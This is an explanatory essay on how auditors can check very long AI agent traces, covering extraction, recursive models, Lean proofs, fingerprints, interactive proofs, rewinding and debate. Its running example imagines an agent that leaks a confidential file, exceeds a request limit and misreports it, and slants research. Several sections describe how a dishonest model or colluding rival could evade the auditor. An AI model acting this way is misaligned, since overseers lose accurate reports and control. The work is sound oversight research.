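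The evidence for the links is weaker than for the hints as a whole. In the same smaller test, removing the links while keeping the other hints lowered the catch rate of Qwen3.6-Flash from 51% to 44%, but raised that of GPT-4.1-mini from 18% to 28% and that of GPT-5.4-mini from 43% to 51%. With 200 bad traces, chance could explain differences of several points. The traces were also short enough for each extractor to read in full, and both stages together used 33,000 to 41,000 input tokens. Since no connections had been cut by splitting, how much the links help with a split trace remains untested.

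### Letting the auditor decide where to look

All these designs fix the order of reading in advance. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model choose the order. Its method stores the long text as a variable in a programming environment and at first gives the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model then writes code to search the text, split it, and call itself or a smaller model on any part. A loop in the code can make thousands of such calls.

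The advantage was greatest on a task that required comparing almost all pairs of entries in a text of only 32,000 tokens. The score, out of 100, combines the share of reported answers that are correct with the share of correct answers reported. GPT-5 scored 0.1 both when it read the text directly and when it relied on repeated summaries. A recursive version, with GPT-5-mini answering the smaller calls, scored 58. Letting those calls make further calls raised the score to as much as 76. The gain probably came from using the model to interpret individual entries and code to combine the results.

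On questions about document collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, which are longer than the trace in the running example, repeated summarising scored 70.5 and the recursive version about 91. A coding agent that could search the same documents as a file scored 94, so recursion isn't always necessary for a high score. The answers to these questions were also somewhere in the text, so a model could search for likely keywords and stop once it found the answer. To confirm that an agent *never* ran a forbidden command, an auditor has to cover the whole trace. The developer can check that coverage by having the software record which parts of the trace the auditor opened.

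The auditor must also divide the work well. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model than GPT-5, scored only 23 on the pairs task and did no better with deeper recursion, because it often made syntax errors in its code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and reports that deeper recursion caused redundant calls, malformed output, long delays and much higher token use. Training may help. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of recursive work, its scores on unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28%.

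*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to make such calls as they write. Each call gives a sub-question to a fresh instance of the model, which sees only that question and returns only its answer. This is close to Ought's original idea. It could also make auditing easier, because the trace of an agent that worked this way would split naturally at the calls. An auditor could judge each instance from its question, the answers to its sub-questions and the answer it gave.

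### Which claims each design can settle

The table assumes that the auditor can recognize a fault when it reads the relevant text.

| Design | Local claims | Counting claims | Comparing claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pieces | Yes, if false alarms per piece are very rare | Yes, if each reader returns a count | Only if both facts are in one piece |
| Running summary | Yes | Yes, with a stored total | If the first fact stays in the notes |
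| Summaries of summaries | Can find a violation but not rule one out | Only if every summary carries the count | If both facts survive each level |
| Hybrid of the two | As for the tree | As for the tree | Better than the tree for nearby pieces |
| Ledger, built piece by piece | Yes, for listed kinds of event | Yes, with a program adding up | Yes, for facts the ledger records |
| Extract-and-evaluate | Can find a violation but not rule one out | Poorly, since it drops most steps | If the extractor picks both steps |
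| Extraction with links | As above, with better extraction | As above | More likely, if both steps name the same file |
| Recursive calls | Yes, if the code covers every piece | Yes | Yes, if the code compares the right facts |

None of the designs can confirm a claim about the whole trace, such as that the agent did not slant its research. Summaries can suggest a pattern, but they tend to lose the small choices that make up the slant. A two-pass ledger does better. The first pass establishes the agent's final conclusion. In the second, each of the 160 readers lists the analytical choices in its piece and notes whether each one favoured that conclusion. This requires reading 8 million tokens.

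Suppose the ledger lists 40 choices and 32 of them favoured the conclusion. If each choice had been equally likely to go either way, 32 or more would favour the conclusion in about one trace in 11,000. But an honest analysis can also lean one way, for example because most of the errors it corrected in the raw data happened to count against the conclusion. The auditor would have good reason to have someone examine the 32 choices, but it could not conclude from the count alone that the agent was biased.

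## Asking the audited model for a proof that is short to check

The designs in the last section leave all the work to the auditor. Alternatively, the audited model can prove its answer in a form that takes far less effort to check than to produce. If an agent spends 4 million tokens finding two factors of a large number, the factors serve as a *certificate*, and the auditor can check that their product equals the number without reading the trace. Papers on such methods call the audited model the *prover* and the auditor the *verifier*.

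### A theorem found by 10,000 agents

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down, and OpenAI's system proved that it can. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem. They found the proof in about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI figures quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

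That is 32,500 times the length of the trace in the running example. At the list prices given earlier, reading it all once would cost at least $13,000 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and just over a million dollars with Claude Fable 5.2. Either model might still miss an error.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a version in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A Lean file states a theorem exactly and gives a proof. A small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so nobody has to read the reasoning to find out whether the theorem is true. The program has no context window and needs no knowledge of fluids, so the auditor's limits in context length, reading and ability don't affect this part of the check. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

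The Lean proof may be very long, but the auditor only has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, and confirm that the proof has no gaps. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets a file compile with a step missing, and a file can also introduce extra axioms. The auditor has to rule out both, which a program can do.

### What the proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean checks the proof of whatever statement the file contains, which may not be the statement somebody wanted. Buckmaster and Alpöge, mathematicians working on the same questions, proved a result about the related Euler equations at about the same time as OpenAI. OpenAI noted that the two Euler results differ in whether an outside force acts on the fluid. Lean would accept a correct proof of either, so someone has to read the statement to know which one was proved. The definitions matter just as much, because if a file accidentally defined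 "solution" so that nothing qualifies, every claim about all solutions would be true but worthless. An auditor who knows the subject still has to check for such mistakes, but only has to read the statement and its definitions.

The written proof that accompanies a Lean file may also differ from it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result because the theorem was true and the new proof was valid, but this was not the proof they had submitted.

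Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof. Lemma 8.6 of the written version bounds a function's derivatives up to order m, using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They say the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that it is wrong. An auditor that only needs the main theorem can ignore these mismatches, but one that wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 has to check the lemma separately.

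They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. This result is about all possible texts, and it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing a particular theorem with its Lean version. A model can also help. Once they had named Lemma 8.6, GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch in under four minutes.

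Checking a proof also doesn't show how the agents behaved while they searched for it, because a Lean proof is equally valid however they found it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for almost a year with heavy use of AI tools, including OpenAI's, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on their sessions or had access to them. OpenAI wrote that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out. Complete logs of the agents' tool calls could settle whether an agent opened the pair's drafts, but not what the model had learned in training, which took place before the logs began.

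Certificates also tend to work in only one direction. A prover can show that the agent broke a rule by pointing to one forbidden command, but no single passage would show that the agent kept the rule. A prover can still help with claims about the whole trace, provided the auditor retains something from its own reading.

### Keeping a fingerprint of the trace

Suppose the auditor sees the trace only once, while the agent is working, and can't store it. Later, the company that runs the agent hands over what it says is a complete copy. The auditor can detect any alteration if it has kept a *fingerprint*, a number computed from the original trace as it arrived. An ordinary program can do the computation, so the trace doesn't have to fit in the auditor's context window.

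The program treats the trace as a list of n numbers, one for each token. It picks a prime p larger than any of them and does all its arithmetic modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 then form what mathematicians call a field of size p. Before the trace begins, the program picks a secret number r at random from this field and sets the fingerprint F to 0. For each new number a in the trace, it updates

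F ← F × r + a (mod p)

After n numbers, F is the value at the point r of the polynomial

a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + a₂xⁿ⁻² + … + aₙ

whose coefficients are the data. The program stores only r and F. With p = 101, r = 10 and the data 3, 1, 4, the fingerprint goes from 3 to 31 to 314, which leaves a remainder of 11. A copy that reads 3, 1, 5 gives 12, and the auditor rejects it.

A false copy of the same length defines a different polynomial. It passes only if the two polynomials have the same value at r, which means r is a root of their difference. The difference has degree at most n − 1, and a nonzero polynomial of that degree has at most n − 1 roots in a field. Since r was equally likely to be any of p values, the false copy passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p, which is below n/p.

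For a million items and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, a prime of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, the bound is about one in 2.3 trillion. For the 4 million tokens of the running example, it is about one in 580 billion. The program needs 16 bytes to store the two numbers. The bound holds even against a cheat with unlimited computing power, because it doesn't rest on any unproven cryptographic assumption.

It does depend on r staying secret until the copy has arrived. In the small example, a cheat who knows that r is 10 can submit 3, 2, 95, which also has the fingerprint 11. That copy would fail for all 100 other values of r.

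### Asking about a single item

A matching fingerprint shows that the copy is genuine, but the program has to process the entire copy to check this. This is wasteful if the auditor wants only one fact, as in the INDEX problem, where the question comes after the n bits of data and an unaided reader needs memory proportional to n.

A prover that has stored the bits can reduce this. The program divides a million bits into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 and keeps a fingerprint of each block, using the same r. When the question arrives, the prover sends the block that contains the answer. The program checks the block against its fingerprint and reads the bit. In the running example, fingerprints for all 160 pieces would take 1,280 bytes, and the auditor could ask for piece 12 alone and know that nobody had altered it.

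Larger blocks let the program store fewer fingerprints but require the prover to send more. Cormode and colleagues cite a proof that this trade-off is unavoidable when the prover sends a single message and the auditor doesn't reply. In that case, memory times message length must be at least of order n.

If the two sides exchange several messages, both quantities shrink to roughly the logarithm of n. One way to do this is to combine the data in pairs, level by level, until a single number remains. The program picks a secret random number for each level and replaces each pair of neighbours L and R with L + r₁R at the first level, L + r₂R at the second, and so on. A million items take 20 levels. The program can compute the final number in one pass over the data, since each item contributes a fixed multiple of itself.

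To answer a question, the prover sends the item and its neighbour. The program combines them, reveals r₁, and requests the neighbour of the result at the next level. They repeat this up to the top, where the program compares the final result with the number it stored. A prover that sends a false item must do so before the program reveals r₁, and a false pair gives the correct combination for at most one of the p possible values of r₁. The same applies at every level, so the program accepts a false item with probability at most 20/p.

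| Method, for a million bits | What the auditor's program stores | What the prover sends |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1,000,000 bits | Nothing |
| One fingerprint | 2 numbers | 1,000,000 bits |
| 1,000 fingerprints | 1,001 numbers | 1,000 bits |
| Exchange over 20 levels | About 22 numbers | 21 numbers |

Interaction requires the prover to be available when the auditor asks questions, and every exchange adds delay, whereas the auditor can check a single-message proof at any time. Answering a question interactively also uses up the program's secrets, so the program needs a fresh set for each question, all prepared before the data arrive. In *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011) built and tested both interactive and single-message proofs. For many problems, a few megabytes of memory and messages were enough even for terabytes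 of data.

Proofs of this type can also verify totals and comparisons over a whole stream. Suppose the files in the running example are numbered, aᵢ is 1 if the user declared file i confidential and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is the number of times the agent sent file i out. The sum of the products aᵢbᵢ is zero exactly when the agent sent out no confidential file. With a prover's help, the auditor can verify that sum using memory that grows only roughly as the logarithm of the number of files. This would catch the leak of the spreadsheet that the user mentions in piece 12 and the agent sends in piece 140.

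But a program first has to turn the trace into numbers, which it can do for email attachments but not for unsound arguments.

### Work that rests on judgement

Much of an agent's work depends on answers that must come from a person or a large collection of facts. Theorists model such a source as an *oracle*, which anyone can query without seeing how it produces its answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract written by a language model. A person has to judge whether each passage is acceptable, and having an expert read the whole contract is expensive.

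The methods behind fingerprints don't work in this case because they turn every step of a computation into arithmetic, and an oracle supplies answers without a formula to convert. A proof method for such work must therefore be valid for every possible oracle, a property theorists call *relativizing*. AISI's alignment team thinks results on interactive proofs must have this property to be useful for AI safety.

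No efficient method can produce a proof that is short to check for every computation. For example, a procedure might ask a person a million unrelated yes-or-no questions and report whether the number of yeses is odd. The audited model can reverse the result by misreporting one answer. An auditor that repeats 1,000 of the questions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false answer, and it would have to repeat nearly all of them to be fairly sure of finding it. Debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, avoids this problem by assuming that one of them is truthful.

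Chen and colleagues don't make that assumption. They restrict the computation instead. A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change, whichever answers those are. In outline, the audit then goes as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and fixes a list of all the questions it asked and the answers it received.
2. It proves, by methods for ordinary computations, that the output follows from this list.
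3. The auditor picks some entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle itself.

If the output is false and the prover has passed the second step, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. With t random questions, the auditor misses all of them with probability at most

(1 − ε)ᵗ

The auditor needs about 1/ε questions, multiplied by a constant that depends on the required certainty. The protocol uses 2/ε. With ε = 5%, that is 40 questions, which leaves a 13% chance of missing a false result. Asking 90 questions brings the chance below 1%.

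Like a random sample of pieces, these checks work at any length but usually miss a single fault. In a robust computation, however, one false answer can't change the result, so the prover would have to give false answers in many places to change it.

As with a sampled trace, the prover has to commit to the list before the auditor draws the sample. In one protocol, the prover first sends a short cryptographic code computed from the whole list. It can later reveal any entry and show that it matches the code, but it can't change an entry without being caught. This is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also have protocols that are secure against any prover, but the auditor's work then grows with the number of questions asked during the computation.

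If a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers, the auditor can test the prover's list by asking the oracle a single question at a random point. This works for the same reason that a fingerprint does, and the computation need not be robust. Any database can be converted into this form, but human judgement can't, because the random point will almost never correspond to a real question that a person could answer.

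### Restoring the model to a saved state

If the prover is a language model on a machine that the auditor controls, the auditor can keep the model's answers fixed without cryptography by saving its state and returning to it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) calls this rewinding and builds a proof method on it.

If the audited model never sends its full list, it could invent entries as the auditor asks for them, making each one fit its earlier answers. To prevent this, the auditor saves the model's state at the point where the list should be complete. The auditor asks for entry 17, restores the saved state, and asks for entry 3,052. The restored state contains nothing from the first question, so the second answer can't depend on the first. The answers are the same as if the model had written out the whole list in advance.

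For an ε-robust computation, a single run of this method accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3, however powerful the prover is. Ten runs, each starting from the same saved state, reduce this bound to 1 in 59,049. After the auditor has studied the computation once, its work depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, and hardly at all on the computation's size.

The guarantee fails if the prover has any memory that the auditor doesn't restore. An agent that can write to a shared file or message another agent could leave itself a note about the first question. So if the agent has tools, the auditor has to restore the files as well as the model, and block outside communication during questioning. An outside evaluator who can reach a model only through a company's chat interface can't use the method.

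Guan and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guessed the digit from only six bright pixels of an image, and it was correct for 59.4% of random selections. The computation ran the classifier on many different selections from one image and reported whether most of the guesses matched a proposed digit. They increased the number of selections from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million.

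The auditor needed about 76 questions at every size because the robustness stayed near 0.31. At that level, that many random checks reduce the chance of missing a false claim to about one in two trillion. At the largest size, the auditor asked 840,000 times fewer questions than the full computation required and took an eighth of the time. Below about 7 million selections, running the computation directly was faster. At the larger sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run.

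These times understate the possible benefit in one respect. Looking up a guess took less than a billionth of a second, while asking a person or a large model takes far longer, so asking fewer questions would matter more than it did here. However, Guan and colleagues did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, and a real model would have to copy its state each time.

More seriously, the test didn't need a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor could have estimated the majority by sampling about 76 selections itself. The proof method is useful when a computation processes the oracle's answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, and theirs did neither. They also picked 50 images on which the small version of the computation was fairly robust. The experiment therefore shows that the method runs and what resources it requires, but not that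 it helps with a realistic audit.

### Checks by people who make mistakes

In these proofs, the oracle's answers are correct by definition, and the auditor makes no mistakes in its checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a single model and may get some checks wrong. Each passed check adds evidence for the claim, and the person accepts it once the evidence crosses a threshold set in advance, or rejects it after a single failed check.

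Each additional check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and violates one of them. Checking a random requirement finds the violation one time in 20, so the person needs 59 random checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%. If they do each check correctly 99% of the time, they will accept a schedule with no violations only 55% of the time. Checking the 20 requirements one by one would be quicker and safer.

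Checks that expose a false claim half the time work much better. To test whether the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, is C, a person can pick a random column v of zeros and ones and compare A(Bv) with Cv. A wrong C passes at most half the time. Five such checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong C to about 3%, while a correct C passes all five 95% of the time. In a similar example, Zhang and colleagues show that five small checks can meet the targets for both kinds of error, while doing the whole multiplication with the same effort would not, though they had to assume how tiring each task is.

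A check therefore needs a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. The questions people ask a chatbot in ordinary use have no such guarantee. In simulations on two sets of hard questions, a second language model took the person's place. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Whether real reasoning is robust

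Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural to expect where human judgement is involved, because people make mistakes, and a result that would change if a handful of their answers did doesn't mean much anyway. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust, but suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make many of them robust.

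Redundancy doesn't solve the problem in their own contract example if the claim is that every passage is acceptable. With 1,000 passages, changing one answer reverses the result. If five people judge each passage, changing three of the 5,000 answers is enough, because three is a majority on a single passage, and that is an even smaller fraction. Asking more people protects against random mistakes, but a dishonest prover can put all its false answers on one passage.

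The developer could weaken the claim to "at least 95% of the passages are acceptable". If all 1,000 passages are acceptable, the result stays the same when any 50 answers are changed, so ε is 5%. But then the auditor could simply sample passages itself, as in the experiment with digits.

The method is most promising for work with several stages and a stable result. An agent might screen 10,000 scientific papers for relevance, judge the quality of those that remain, and average their findings. Later questions depend on earlier answers, so sampling alone would not verify the result. But a few hundred misjudged papers may hardly change the average, unless one very large study dominates it.

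In a step-by-step argument, by contrast, a single wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. If a proof has 40 steps and each depends on the one before, ε is below 1/40 and the auditor has to check nearly all of them. A single error can often break a computer program too, and a single counterexample refutes a claim that an agent never did something.

A computation's robustness is also difficult to measure. Guan and colleagues could calculate it exactly because they only had to count how many votes would have to change to reverse a majority. For a more complicated procedure, a developer can change some answers at random and rerun the procedure, but robustness has to hold for the most damaging changes, not just typical ones.

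Finally, the auditor needs an exact description of the computation before it can ask for a proof. An agent that works for days decides on its steps as it goes, so its trace doesn't follow a procedure written in advance. It could write up its work afterwards as a fixed series of small questions, but the auditor would have to judge whether that series is a sensible way to reach the conclusion. Chen and colleagues say that tasks nobody can describe exactly are an open problem.

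In the running example, the ledger listed 40 analytical choices behind the agent's conclusion. If the conclusion would still hold after any four of them were reversed, it can be false only if at least five choices were bad. An expert who reviews 20 choices at random has a 98% chance of seeing at least one of those five. If the conclusion depends entirely on the choice to drop one outlier, the same review has a 50% chance of missing that choice.

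## Having a second model point to the error

An expert who reviews 20 of the 40 analytical choices at random may miss the one that matters, but a second model that has studied the analysis could name it. *Debate* can help a weaker auditor, usually called the judge in papers on the subject, in this way. In the version best suited to long traces, the audited model writes out all its work, a rival model names one step that it says is wrong, and the auditor checks that step against the earlier results it uses. The auditor rejects the answer if the step is wrong and lets it stand if the step is right.

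### From halving a dispute to naming a step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. They expected debate to work if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

One example is a dispute over how many prime numbers are below some very large number. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debaters keep halving the disputed range in this way until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

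The same method can settle a count in the running example. Suppose the agent made 900 paid requests but claims to have made 480, within its limit of 500. It has to say how many of the 480 fall in the first 80 pieces and how many in the last 80. At least one of those figures must be too low, and the rival picks a half with too low a figure. After at most eight rounds, they disagree about only one piece, and the auditor reads its 25,000 tokens and counts the requests.

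Irving and colleagues showed that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing time can settle any question in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, even if the solution takes exponentially many steps. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real model might know that the total is wrong without being able to work out which half contains the error.

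*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate protocols that limit the work an honest debater has to do. In the simplest one, the audited model writes out the whole computation, and the rival points to a faulty step and the earlier results it uses. An honest rival can find the fault by running the same computation once and comparing the two versions. It wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

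The computation can include questions for a person, and the auditor has to ask a real person only a fixed number of them, however long the computation is. For the long contract in the last section, if a rival names passage 614 as the bad one, a person has to judge only that passage.

This protocol belongs to a family called debate with *cross-examination*, in which the participants can question separate copies of a debater. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* (2020) that they turned to cross-examination because dishonest debaters made vague statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. If someone saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it has to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting the original. With a language model, deleting the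 later messages from its context has the same effect, much like rewinding a prover. A complete written trace also commits the audited model, provided it can't edit the trace after receiving the accusation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analysed judgements on which people may disagree. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The audited model excludes one study as flawed and estimates that three quarters of people would agree. If the rival objects, human raters judge the study, and the audited model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

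This protocol requires that small changes in people's answers have only a limited effect on the result. If the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements then depends on K² and not on the length of the computation, but it can still be enormous. With K = 1, the published protocol takes 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, judgements of the disputed question, because it has to measure agreement to within a fraction of a percentage point. The proof uses generous constants, so a practical version would probably need far fewer.

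### How few bits the auditor has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the fewest bits an auditor can read and still always reach the right verdict. The count includes bits read from the input and from both debaters' messages, but not the total length of the messages, which can be enormous.

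They describe a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one by a fixed rule such as AND or OR. If the circuit has s gates, the auditor needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

A circuit with four gates, small enough to check by hand, determines whether an agent sent out a confidential file without permission. Its five input bits record that file A was confidential (1) but not sent (0), that file B was confidential (1) and sent (1), and that the user gave no permission (1). The audited model's answer is that there was no breach, so it has to write 0 for the last gate.

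| Gate | Rule | Correct value | Audited model's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A was confidential AND A was sent | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B was confidential AND B was sent | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Gate 1 OR gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Gate 3 AND there was no permission | 1 | 0 |

The rival names gate 2, which takes two bits because there are four gates. The auditor reads those two bits, the value the audited model wrote for gate 2, and the gate's two inputs. The audited model wrote 0, but 1 AND 1 is 1, so the auditor rejects the claim after reading five bits.

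The audited model could have written the correct 1 for gate 2 and a false 0 for gate 3, but then the rival would have named gate 3. If every gate follows from its inputs, the last one must be 1, which reveals the breach. The rival then names the last gate and the auditor reads the 1. The general proof is that correct steps from true inputs can't lead to a false result, so a false result means at least one gate is wrong, and the rival can name it. If the audited model is honest, every gate is right and no accusation succeeds.

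Using five bits saves nothing here, since the auditor could have read the five inputs directly, but the method does reduce reading for larger computations. In a computation of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps, naming a step takes 20 bits and checking it takes three, for a total of 23. Doubling the number of steps adds one bit.

The auditor can't do much better. Suppose it reads ℓ bits and uses what it has read so far to decide where to look next. Its first bit always comes from the same place, its second from one of two places and its third from one of four, so there are at most 2^ℓ − 1 places it could ever look. If the correct answer depends on all n input bits, those places must include every one of them. The auditor therefore has to read more than log₂(n) bits, or at least 20 for a million input bits. An auditor that chooses at random where to look and may be wrong a third of the time still needs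 at least log₂(n) − 3 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that an auditor reading a number of bits proportional to log n can decide everything that debate can efficiently decide. These are exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra information that depends only on the input's length. To prove that so few bits are enough, they applied the method to the auditor's own work. The audited model also writes out the calculation that the auditor would have made to decide the debate, and the rival names a faulty step in it. If the input has a million bits and the calculation takes a million squared steps, the auditor reads about 2 × 20 + 3 = 43 bits. Problems outside PSPACE/poly can't be decided this way, because an auditor that reads so few bits can only ever look in a limited number of places, and the debaters can leave out all the rounds it would never read.

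The paper's conclusion mentions "around 20 queries" for a million-bit input, whatever the complexity of the problem. That is about the lower bound. The number the proof guarantees is larger by a factor that depends on the problem.

For a language model, the unit is a passage of text rather than a bit. If the steps in the running example average 500 tokens, the trace has 8,000 steps. To show that the agent emailed out the confidential spreadsheet, the rival points to the step in piece 140 where the agent attached it and the step in piece 12 where the user gave the warning. The auditor reads only those two steps, about 1,000 tokens, and judges only one accusation, so false alarms don't add up over 160 readings.

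The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that real models will achieve this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such small amounts of reading would be enough for debaters with limited computing power, and whether debates between actual language models would show the same pattern.

### What the auditor takes for granted

Steps in a trace seldom list what they depend on, whereas every gate in a circuit has two known inputs. If the rival cites the warning and the email, the audited model may reply that the user lifted the restriction in piece 90, so the auditor needs another round and a third passage. A step such as "the data support this conclusion" may depend on hundreds of earlier results, or on reasoning the model never wrote down.

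Sometimes no single step is wrong, as in the slanted analysis. Barnes and Christiano encountered a similar problem when dishonest debaters made true statements that were misleading when taken together. They added a separate question about which answer the statements supported, so the opponent could also attack the implication. This gives the rival something to point to, but the auditor may have to look at all 40 choices to decide who is right.

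The auditor also needs access to the true input. Irving and colleagues let debaters show the judge small parts of a text that is too long to read, but only if the debaters can't falsify those parts. A debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. For a trace, the auditor can check that the parts it is shown are genuine by using the software's own log or a fingerprint of the original.

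Even a small error rate in checking single steps can be serious, because the rival chooses the step. Suppose the auditor would wrongly reject 1% of correct steps. In a trace of 8,000 correct steps, a false accusation would succeed on 80, and a rival whose only goal is to win will look for one of them. A dishonest audited model can likewise try to place its error where the auditor tends to miss errors. The 2023 protocol allows for judgements that vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the auditor is consistently wrong about some questions.

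Finally, debate still requires the rival to read the whole trace. The rival may have a window of only a million tokens, and like any other model it can miss things in long texts. Reducing how much the auditor reads doesn't reduce how much the rival has to read. If the rival overlooks the fault, or is a copy of the audited model and withholds the fault, nothing directs the auditor to the faulty step. The catch rate of the whole procedure therefore can't exceed the rival's, so a developer should measure the rival's catch rate separately.

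### Flaws that neither model can locate

A competent and honest rival may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano found this when they tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called these *obfuscated arguments* and thought one could be built for every physics question they had studied.

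They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be hard to factor. A quick test shows that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can pick some number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of the two claims is false but can't reliably tell which. If it could, it could repeat the question on smaller and smaller ranges until it found a factor, which nobody can do quickly.

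A construction in formal logic shows how fast the flaw can disappear from view. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either side can tell. It then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

F is false, so exactly one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can defend each claim with two more of the same kind. That gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After 20 rounds there are 2²⁰ claims, and still only one is false.

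If one of an argument's N steps is flawed and the rival can't locate it, checking a step at random finds the flaw with probability 1/N. In the computation of 2²⁰ steps, an auditor with a rival that could locate the flaw needed only 23 bits. Without such a rival, one random check has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the flaw, and a thousand checks have a chance of about 0.1%.

The auditor can't reject every long argument that the rival distrusts, because an honest argument may also have thousands of steps that all have to be right, and a dishonest rival can say that there is surely a mistake somewhere. Whether or not there is one, almost any step the auditor checks will be correct. The honest debater may find the other side's argument suspicious, but for reasons based on long experience that it can't explain to a layperson.

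Requiring the audited model to write out its full argument solves part of the problem. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested this, and the reply was that it works only for arguments short enough for the debaters to write down. Doubly-efficient debate has the same limit, since its guarantee covers only work that a person could in principle have checked by reading all of it.

A finished trace is already written down, so a rival can redo any step if the trace includes its inputs and method. The difficulty returns when the agent asserts something it hasn't derived. Suppose the agent claims that no input can crash its program, and supports this with a million claims, each covering a range of inputs. The rival has a crash report showing that some input does crash the program, but not which one. The agent's conclusion is therefore false, but without an efficient way to find the input,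 the rival can only guess which claim to challenge.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that an auditor can trust an argument only if random checks would reveal its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. The second condition is close to the robustness that proofs from a single model require.

### Asking the rival for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded by requiring the rival only to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than to locate the flaw. The audited model then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong.

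A round goes as follows:

1. The audited model (the prover) breaks its current claim into a small number of subclaims.
2. The rival (the estimator) gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The audited model picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the rival's estimates. The audited model earns points if it correctly predicts the direction of the rival's errors, and it earns more points for bigger errors.

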